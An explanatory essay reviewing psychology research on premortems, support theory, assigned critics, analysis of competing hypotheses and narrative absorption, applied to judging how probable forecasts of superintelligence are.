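An imagined failure is also a story, so plausibility bias applies to it as much as to the original scenario. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), one reason is that when an outcome is easy to understand, they take that as evidence that it was probable. They may also settle on a single cause and neglect other reasonable explanations. A premortem could lead to the same errors, because it deliberately has people think about a failure as if it had already happened.

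Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students, some of them before an exam, to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure. Their judgments depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on what the thoughts were. A reader who quickly finds three good reasons for failure may therefore become more confident of failure than the reasons justify.

Suppose a reader's premortem produces a detailed account of a war over Taiwan in 2029 that closes the chip factories and delays superintelligence past 2035. The reader finds it easy to picture and gives it 25%. The reader can check that figure with the conjunction rule by estimating how many of 1,000 futures that start like ours include every step. The reader thinks 100 contain such a war by 2029. In 60 of those, the factories close for long enough to matter, and in 40 of those 60, superintelligence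 would otherwise have arrived by 2035. The whole story happens in 40 of the 1,000 futures, or 4%, so most of the original 25% came from the story's coherence.

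## Does listing ways a scenario could fail lower confidence in it?

Listing ways a scenario could fail usually lowers confidence in it, as long as the reasons are plausible and come to mind fairly easily. In one early experiment, it also made people's confidence more accurate, but researchers have rarely tested whether premortems do the same. People who struggle to fill a long list of objections can end up more certain than before. Someone who supplies a list for readers can also move their estimates by choosing which possibilities to mention.

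Unlike a premortem, considering the opposite (listing reasons against one's own judgment) doesn't require pretending that the failure has already happened.

### Trying to be fair

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this method with asking people to be fair. They built on an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Both sides rated the studies that supported their position more highly, and both ended up with more extreme views.

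In the new experiment, one group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The other group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly, or as poorly, if its results had pointed the other way. Stafford (2017) reports in *How to overcome bias* that the first group was as biased as the people in the original experiment, while the second showed no such bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair.

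Most people probably think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. A reader impressed by a scenario's graph of AI progress could take on a more specific task by asking, "Would I trust this method if the graph showed a slowdown?" General advice seems much weaker. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) point out that writers have long urged people to consider alternatives, apparently with little effect on how people judge. Practice may help more. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training games with personal feedback made people less likely to look only for confirming evidence in a later business case.

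### Reasons against one's own answer

Lord and colleagues measured how people rated evidence, not how accurate their probabilities were. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had tested accuracy with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer. The table shows the results for the 68 people who completed the task properly.

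| | Normal instructions | After listing all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, or more than two thirds, but only 2.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 4 came from more correct answers, although this increase was not statistically significant by itself.

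In a second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, cutting calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009. Overconfidence also fell, from 7.4 points to 5.2, but that drop was not statistically significant. A single objection therefore helps, but much less than a thorough search.

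Writing one reason for and one reason against produced no significant improvement. The reasons against were often minor qualifications of the reasons for, as if people had started from the supporting reason. Readers who list a scenario's strengths alongside its weaknesses may have the same problem, so listing only the weaknesses is probably better.

People also found the task hard. Of the 66 who had to write reasons against their own answers, 11 wrote mostly supporting reasons instead. In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated with how strong they thought the reasons for their answer were (0.66 for the first reason listed) but not with how strong they thought the reasons against it were. Looking for objections seems to have made people more cautious in general without making them weigh each objection. This is a weakness when checking a scenario, because one objection that rules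 the scenario out should count for more than several that would only delay it.

### Any plausible alternative

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, studied people explaining how an event could happen, a task closer to reading a scenario. Explaining an event makes people think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman asked whether explaining a different outcome would undo this effect, and whether it had to be the opposite outcome.

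One of their three experiments used a real forecast. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read reports on the seven teams in a division. Most of them then explained how the Montreal Expos could have finished first, and some of those also explained how another team could have won.

| What participants explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
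| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining the Expos' success raised their estimated chances by 23 points, and explaining a plausible rival's success removed most or all of that increase. Explaining the success of the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, made no significant difference. Similarly, a reader testing a scenario about superintelligence will probably learn little by imagining that an asteroid prevents it, and would do better to imagine a slowdown in research.

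The second explanation did not have to contradict the first. In an experiment with 548 students and two fictional school football teams, explaining a narrow win and then a large win by the same team also removed the bias. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise the event is less predictable than it seemed, so they begin to imagine other outcomes unprompted.

But these exercises only returned people's estimates to what they would have been without any explaining, and those estimates may have been wrong too. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams.

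### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such totals in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

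P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the specific ways something could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually increases its support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make them pay more attention to ones they had already considered. Listing the ways a scenario could fail therefore usually lowers its judged probability, while listing the ways it could happen raises it.

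Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The others saw a longer list with the same two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". The three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but they received 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

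In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, when they should have added up to 100% because exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. One group of medical students estimated the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and another group the probability that he would die during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People apparently judge two broad possibilities sensibly, but give too high a probability to a specific one when they compare it with a vague "everything else".

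Scenarios often describe in detail how an outcome comes about but leave "it doesn't happen" as a single possibility with no details. Listing ways the scenario could fail corrects this imbalance but can also create the opposite one. Suppose a reader's support for "superintelligence by 2035" is 6 and for "no superintelligence by 2035" is 4. Listing causes of failure raises the second figure to 8, and listing routes to success raises the first to 10.

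| What the reader has listed | Judged chance of superintelligence by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 / (6 + 4) = 60% |
| Causes of failure | 6 / (6 + 8) = 43% |
| Routes to success | 10 / (10 + 4) = 71% |
| Both | 10 / (10 + 8) = 56% |

The estimate varies by 28 points although the reader has learned nothing new about AI. The same effect could explain the earlier premortem example, in which a reader first put the chance of failure at 30% and then found causes whose probabilities added up to 50%. Support theory predicts such an excess even when 30% is correct.

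Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a scenario, that means listing both the ways it could fail and the ways its headline outcome could happen. Counting imagined futures instead of estimating a probability may also help, since Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking an event into specific cases distorts frequency judgments less than probability judgments.

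The theory suggests that describing two ways for one football team to win should make that team look stronger, but in Hirt and Markman's experiment the second description removed the bias in the team's favour. The difference may be that the students had to explain each result themselves, while the doctors only read a list.

### What the list leaves out

Readers of a list of failures also tend to overlook whatever is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. One diagram showed why a car might not start. Its seven branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged on each branch.

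Other mechanics saw a version with three branches missing. All the cars from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have. Even professional mechanics underestimated causes that the diagram didn't mention.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, but adding detail to the existing branches had little effect. The choice of main headings in a list therefore matters more than the detail under them. If a scenario's author lists "chip shortages" and "power shortages" separately but puts every political obstacle under "regulation", readers may think supply problems are a bigger threat than politics.

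Readers of AI scenarios may find omitted causes of failure even harder to notice than mechanics do. Mechanics can remember cars they have repaired, but nobody has seen superintelligence fail to arrive on schedule for a reason that a forecaster left out.

### When more reasons make people more certain

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many objections to an outcome can make it seem more likely rather than less. In their study, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most also learned who had won, and some of these listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won. The students then estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed if they hadn't been told it.

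| Group | Probability given to the result |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, listed 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew who won, listed 10 alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list 10 alternatives produced almost nine on average, and became more convinced that the war's outcome was inevitable. They also found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues argue that people take the difficulty of thinking of other outcomes as evidence that there are few. The group that listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from the group that listed none, so the experiment is better evidence that long lists can do harm than that short ones help.

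The finding about a past war may also apply to forecasts. Sanna and Schwarz proposed that thinking of 12 ways to fail has about the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed.

The same research group found this backfire again in later experiments. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 strengthened their sense that the result had been likely, unless they blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who furrowed their brows while considering other outcomes also rated the known outcome as more likely, perhaps because this made the task feel harder.

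Journals have since retracted several of Sanna's other papers after another researcher questioned their data. The retractions make independent replications of these experiments more important, though they don't discredit the experiments. Some support comes from separate experiments on beliefs that persist after people learn the evidence was invented. In those experiments, listing many reasons for a different outcome made the original belief stronger.

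The backfire seems to conflict with Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, in which volunteers were asked for every possible reason and the improvement was larger. But they had no quota and gave only about three reasons per question, counting both sides. A reader should therefore stop when the objections run out. If someone who knows little about chip manufacturing can't think of ways for it to go wrong, that mostly reflects their limited knowledge of chips.

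### The reader's list or the author's

When a scenario's author lists the failure points, readers avoid that difficulty because they don't have to think of any themselves. The author may also know about obstacles that most readers would never consider. But the author chooses what to leave out, and the mechanics' estimates suggest that readers won't fully allow for the omissions. A list of only far-fetched failures may not lower confidence in the story, just as the Marlins didn't lower confidence in the Expos.

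In the baseball experiment, it made little difference whether people chose the rival team themselves (45%) or were given a plausible one (45% and 51%). Either way, they wrote the explanation themselves, unlike readers of a printed list of caveats. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 study in which Koehler found that people who generated their own hypotheses before making a prediction considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who judged a hypothesis they had been given.

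None of these experiments used a long story about the future, so the best way to combine the two lists is partly a guess. A reader could write two or three objections before reading the author's, so that the author's headings don't limit the search, and then add any plausible failures from the author's list. The reader could list routes to the headline outcome in the same way. Both lists need an "anything else" entry, and the mechanics' mistake suggests giving it a higher probability than feels natural.

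## Do assigned critics and structured analysis improve judgment?

A reader's objections to a scenario are limited by what that reader knows, so organisations often assign someone else to object. In experiments, groups with an assigned critic have usually produced better plans than groups that look for agreement, although a critic who is playing a part stimulates less new thinking than one who sincerely disagrees. Structured analysis, in which an analyst follows a fixed series of steps, has a weaker record. Its best-known form in intelligence work, analysis of competing hypotheses, has shown little or no benefit in most controlled tests.

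### Critics and counter-plans

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup draws up a proposal and another has the job of attacking it. The critic looks for weak assumptions, missing information and ways the plan could go wrong, but does not have to offer a better plan. The proposers then revise the proposal and may send it back for another round.

Dialectical inquiry requires critics to propose an alternative plan. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones. In his method, one side presents the plan and its assumptions. The other side reverses the main assumptions and builds a complete counter-plan from the same facts. After a debate, the decision-makers agree on which assumptions they believe and base a final plan on them. *Assumptional Analysis* later developed this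 into a more systematic procedure for finding a plan's key assumptions, working out how they affect it, and challenging them.

Suppose an AI company's planners expect its research to go ten times faster once AI writes all its code. A devil's advocate might object that the planners measured how fast people write code, but not how fast they make discoveries. Someone using dialectical inquiry would accept the same measurements, assume that research is limited mainly by computing time, and write a full plan for a company whose research speeds up only slightly.

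Researchers usually compare both methods with consensus, in which group members talk until they reach a decision everyone can accept. Members may disagree, but no one is assigned to do so.

### Better plans, less contented groups

Early field studies found that people who tried dialectical inquiry generally liked it but, as *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* points out, did not show that it led to better plans. Many later experiments used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict a number from several unreliable clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) describe the findings as equivocal and suggest that the order in which people received the material may have affected the results. The task also leaves little room for debating assumptions, which is the main purpose of both methods.

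In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in groups working on a business case. Groups using either of the first two methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working together and more ready to accept the decision. These differences matter much less to someone judging a forecast alone than in a company, where the people who argued about a plan may have to carry it out together.

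Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced individually. Groups that used either form of organised conflict did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not. This is a fairly weak test, because a group can beat its average just by adopting its best member's ideas.

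Researchers have disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result. However, the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to write their plans. Schwenk (1989) devoted a meta-analysis to the dispute.

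There is more agreement that some organised criticism is better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that past research found both methods superior to relying on unchallenged expert advice. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 summary of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. This is encouraging for readers because it concerns individuals and not only groups.

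However, the planning experiments graded recommendations and assumptions and did not compare forecasts with events. A group could list excellent assumptions and still give a 70% chance to an event that should be given 30%.

### Critics who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that assigned critics are a poor substitute for people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of a critic's sincerity from the effect of the critic's arguments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each one saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant that the award should be low.

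The researchers varied the behaviour of another supposed member, person B. In one version, B also favoured a low award. In the others, B argued for a high one, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both of these versions, so any difference between them had to come from what participants believed about B's motives. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

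The role-played critic mainly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if people knew the critic's real opinion. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view, and one whose view nobody knew. This time they measured the number and quality of people's solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all the devil's advocates, even the one who held the assigned view, so being assigned the role apparently weakens a critic's effect.

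In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent might be persuaded, which gives others a reason to examine that opponent's arguments and improve their own. Appointing a critic may also reassure a group that it has considered the objections. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the hypothesis they preferred.

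Defenders of assigned critics can accept all of this. Groups often have no sincere dissenter, or have one who keeps quiet, so they must choose between an assigned critic and none. The planning experiments support using an assigned critic in that case. They also measured a different outcome from the one Nemeth and colleagues studied, and a critic who inspires no new ideas can still point out an error that would have ruined the plan.

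A group should use real disagreement when it is available. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion. The organiser of a debate about *AI 2027* would therefore do better to invite someone who thinks the scenario is wrong than to ask someone who agrees with it to argue against it.

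### What intelligence agencies ask of analysts

Intelligence agencies have done more than most organisations to make criticism routine. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured analytic techniques, set procedures for organising and challenging an analysis.

In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each make the best case they can for competing answers to the same question. This resembles dialectical inquiry, except that the teams may really hold the views they defend. Artner and colleagues reviewed a CIA assessment that used the exercise to examine a foreign country's political future. They thought the analysts developed both hypotheses fully and avoided the bland compromises found in some reports that every office has to approve. But the analysts did not state whether they really disagreed,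 or which events would show that one team was right.

A red team usually plays an adversary and looks for ways to defeat a plan. Its members have to reason from the adversary's aims and knowledge, which is meant to counter mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that foreign leaders would act much as one's own would.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) needs only one analyst. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists all the possible explanations or outcomes and all the important evidence in a table, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well, adds up the scores, checks whether the conclusion depends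 on a few doubtful items, and names future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The unusual part is the scoring, because only the negative ratings count. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence:

| | Ratings | ACH score |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | +2, +2, +2, +2, −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, +1, 0, −1 | −1 |

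ACH ranks B as more likely because its score is closer to zero, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this scoring rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single piece of contrary evidence rarely rules out a claim about a particular case, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

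### How little the agencies had tested

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether structured techniques improved its work.

The few earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2000, an American military college published two experiments on structured hypothesis testing. The method greatly improved analysts' accuracy in one but had little effect in the other. Lehner and Adelman's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* tested ACH with only 24 people, on a more realistic task than most laboratory studies use. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of intelligence work, but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

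Artner and colleagues also mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and a co-author replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable defence of scenarios as preparation, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how probable a scenario is.

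As a first step towards a proper evaluation, the RAND team read 63 intelligence reports to see which used structured techniques. Eighteen did so openly: 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 reports from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 from a mixed sample. These reports generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue.

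This is partly true by definition, since many of the 18 reports used alternative scenarios, which necessarily cover more than one outcome. The reviewers did not check which reports proved correct. Artner and colleagues present the exercise as a model for larger reviews and do not apply its findings to intelligence reports in general.

### A controlled test with 50 analysts

The most informative trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work in their own way. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written reasoning, and Mandel and colleagues examined their probability estimates.

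The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the man had. From this information, the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, treating the traits as independent. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda.

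| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of each trait | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Picking a tribe at random would have been right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The analysts who used ACH had a larger average error, but the difference was not statistically significant.

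ACH did help analysts recognise which traits were useful, but the analysts in the ACH group who recognised this best were hardly more accurate than the rest of the group. One likely reason is that ACH has no step for background rates, which in this problem are the tribes' population shares. An analyst who weighed all 12 traits perfectly but treated the tribes as equally common would give the Acanda tribe a 36% chance and the Conda tribe 33%. The analyst would then choose the Acanda, even though they make up only 5% of the population and the Conda make up 30%.

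The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Both groups' totals were far higher, as the Tel Aviv doctors' had been. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their answers added up to 98% without ACH and 95% with it. Support theory predicts this pattern, and ACH did not prevent it.

Simple arithmetic applied to the analysts' answers worked much better than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts.

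An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.14. Even after adjustment, a typical individual's answers were no better than this even split, and part of the improvement came from moving extreme answers towards the middle. The average of all 50 analysts' answers was better than the even split.

Few analysts in the trial used ACH as intended. After half a day of training, only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. The trial therefore shows how ACH works when newly trained analysts use it, not how it would work if they followed it exactly. Following it exactly might not have helped, though, because the scoring rule discards useful evidence.

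Dhami and colleagues add that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with real ones, where evidence is incomplete and sometimes deceptive. That argument is strong for weighing evidence, but weaker for another purpose of ACH, which is to make analysts consider explanations they would otherwise have missed. The problem named all four tribes, and every analyst in the control group listed them without help, so ACH could not have improved on the control group there.

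Other trials of ACH have also been disappointing. An experiment with the version that the British Cabinet Office teaches found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on how far people were swayed by the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants judged whether a suspect was guilty. Both those who used ACH and those who did not preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Many participants also failed to apply the method properly.

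Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, warns that research often overlooks differences in how agencies teach these techniques. Another version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might do better than the one in the British trial, but an agency that believes its version works could test it just as cheaply.

### A reader with no group

Someone reading a forecast alone can still read a published critique of it. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* tested a similar situation. People studying a company's problems received a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical counter-plan in writing or on video, without meeting the critic. This study and Schwenk's finding about individuals make it reasonable to expect some benefit from reading a good critique of a scenario, although the people in these studies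 were working on business problems and similar tasks.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* examined devil's advocacy in teams where each member held a unique clue and the team needed all the clues to find the best option. Argument can bring out such clues in a team, but a reader who argues alone can draw only on what they already know. It therefore helps to choose critics with different expertise, such as an engineer who builds chip factories and a historian of arms races. Nemeth's results also suggest that critics who really reject the forecast are more useful than an author's own section of possible objections, though the experiments did not test this on readers.

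In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues used a language model as a devil's advocate for groups making decisions with advice from another AI system. When the model generated arguments against that system's recommendation, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to rely on the advice. Adding the devil's advocate did not usually make the task feel much more demanding. The experiment measured how people used AI advice, not how accurately they judged a long forecast.

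A model told to object is also a role-played critic, and the reader knows it would defend the scenario just as readily if asked. Its objections may still be correct, so the reader should check each one separately and not treat their number or forcefulness as evidence against the scenario.

Dialectical inquiry is harder to do alone, because the reader has to build the opposing case as well as judge it. A reader can try a smaller version by writing down the scenario's two or three most important assumptions, reversing one, and asking whether the facts the author cites would still make sense. If they would, those facts do little to support the assumption.

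ACH contains a similar idea that is worth keeping without its scoring rule. The reader asks how likely a piece of evidence would be if the scenario's headline outcome were going to happen, and how likely it would be if not. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by 2035 a 40% chance. A scenario predicts that AI agents will do most routine programming by 2028, and this comes true. The reader thinks this was 90% likely in futures where superintelligence arrives by 2035 and 80% likely in futures where it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

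(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 43%.

The successful prediction barely changes the estimate, because slower futures would probably have included the same event. If the scenario had instead correctly predicted that AI research would triple in speed, which the reader thought 60% likely in the fast futures and 20% likely in the others, the estimate would rise from 40% to 67%. A reader impressed by a scenario's early successes should therefore check what people with slower forecasts predicted for the same years.

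## Why do absorbed readers raise fewer objections?

Objecting to a story takes attention and some willingness to interrupt it, and an absorbed reader may have little of either. Experiments modestly support this explanation. On average, stories provoke slightly fewer objections than other messages, but the effect varies and probably accounts for only part of a story's influence. The effect still matters for premortems, lists of failures and other techniques that rely on readers raising objections, because a reader in the middle of a gripping scenario may struggle to think of any.

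### What absorption does

Psychologists call absorption in a story transportation. Richard Gerrig introduced the term in 1993, comparing a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000) built a theory on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They described transportation as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all centre on a story's events. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may not think of real-world facts that contradict the story.

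Someone weighing an argument instead compares it with their own knowledge and opinions. Green and Brock suggested three ways transportation could change beliefs. Readers may do less counterarguing, which means thinking of objections. The events may feel like personal experience. Readers may also grow fond of the characters and give more weight to what they believe. Only the first involves objections, so a story could persuade a reader who objected as much as usual.

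*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes two possible reasons why absorbed readers object less: following the plot and characters leaves less mental capacity for examining claims, and readers may not want to disturb their own enjoyment.

Newer research complicates the capacity explanation. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews studies in which attention rises and falls during a story. In one 2023 study, people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Absorbed readers evidently keep some access to what they know, but a story tends to call up memories that agree with it.

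Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire after the story. Green and Brock's version has 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rate each from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105.

One sign of absorption is agreeing with the statement that you thought of ways the story could have turned out differently. Gerrig had noticed that people caught up in an unhappy story often try to imagine a way out. So someone reading a scenario that ends in disaster may imagine several happier endings without asking how likely the disaster was.

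### The experiments of 2000

In three of their four experiments, Green and Brock had students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a young girl to death. The students then estimated how often fatal stabbings happen in the United States and in Ohio shopping malls. Those with above-median absorption gave higher estimates in all three. Their answers to the two questions, which had eight options each, were only about one option higher in total, but the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the experiments.

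In the second experiment, 69 students answered questions and then went back through the story to circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed readers circled 4.1 passages on average, and the others circled 10.5.

This fits the idea that absorption suppresses objections, but the story was true, so the circles don't measure how well readers spotted errors. Some of the less absorbed readers may have been too suspicious. The students also stated their beliefs before they started circling, so the experiment can't show whether looking for false notes would have changed those beliefs.

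The fourth experiment tested for cause by trying to reduce absorption directly. Students read a short tale in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, refuse to harm each other. Some read it normally, while others looked for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. One control group read an unrelated story, and another read no story.

| Group | Absorption (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's values (1 to 7) |
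|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Looked for difficult words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Did not read this story | not measured | 4.50 |

Agreement was 0.36 points higher than in the control groups among students who read the story normally, and 0.15 points higher among those who looked for difficult words as they read, so the word task removed more than half of the story's effect. But the students who did the task also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for memory test scores, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts students had listed.

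The word task had been less effective with "Murder at the Mall". Several students said they had tried to look for difficult words but got caught up in the story. Someone who plans to read a gripping scenario critically may have the same trouble.

### How large the effects are

Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined 15 results from nine experiments that compared how much resistance stories and other messages produced. Resistance included counterarguing and reactions such as anger at being pressured. Stories produced slightly less of it (r = −0.107, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one). A randomly chosen story reader would be less resistant than a randomly chosen reader of another message about 56% of the time. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, report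 that the same meta-analysis found r = −0.13 for counterarguing alone.

Transportation is more strongly related to beliefs. Xu and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis that found a correlation of about 0.32 between transportation and agreement with a story. At that correlation, about 60% of readers who are more absorbed than average would also agree with the story more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

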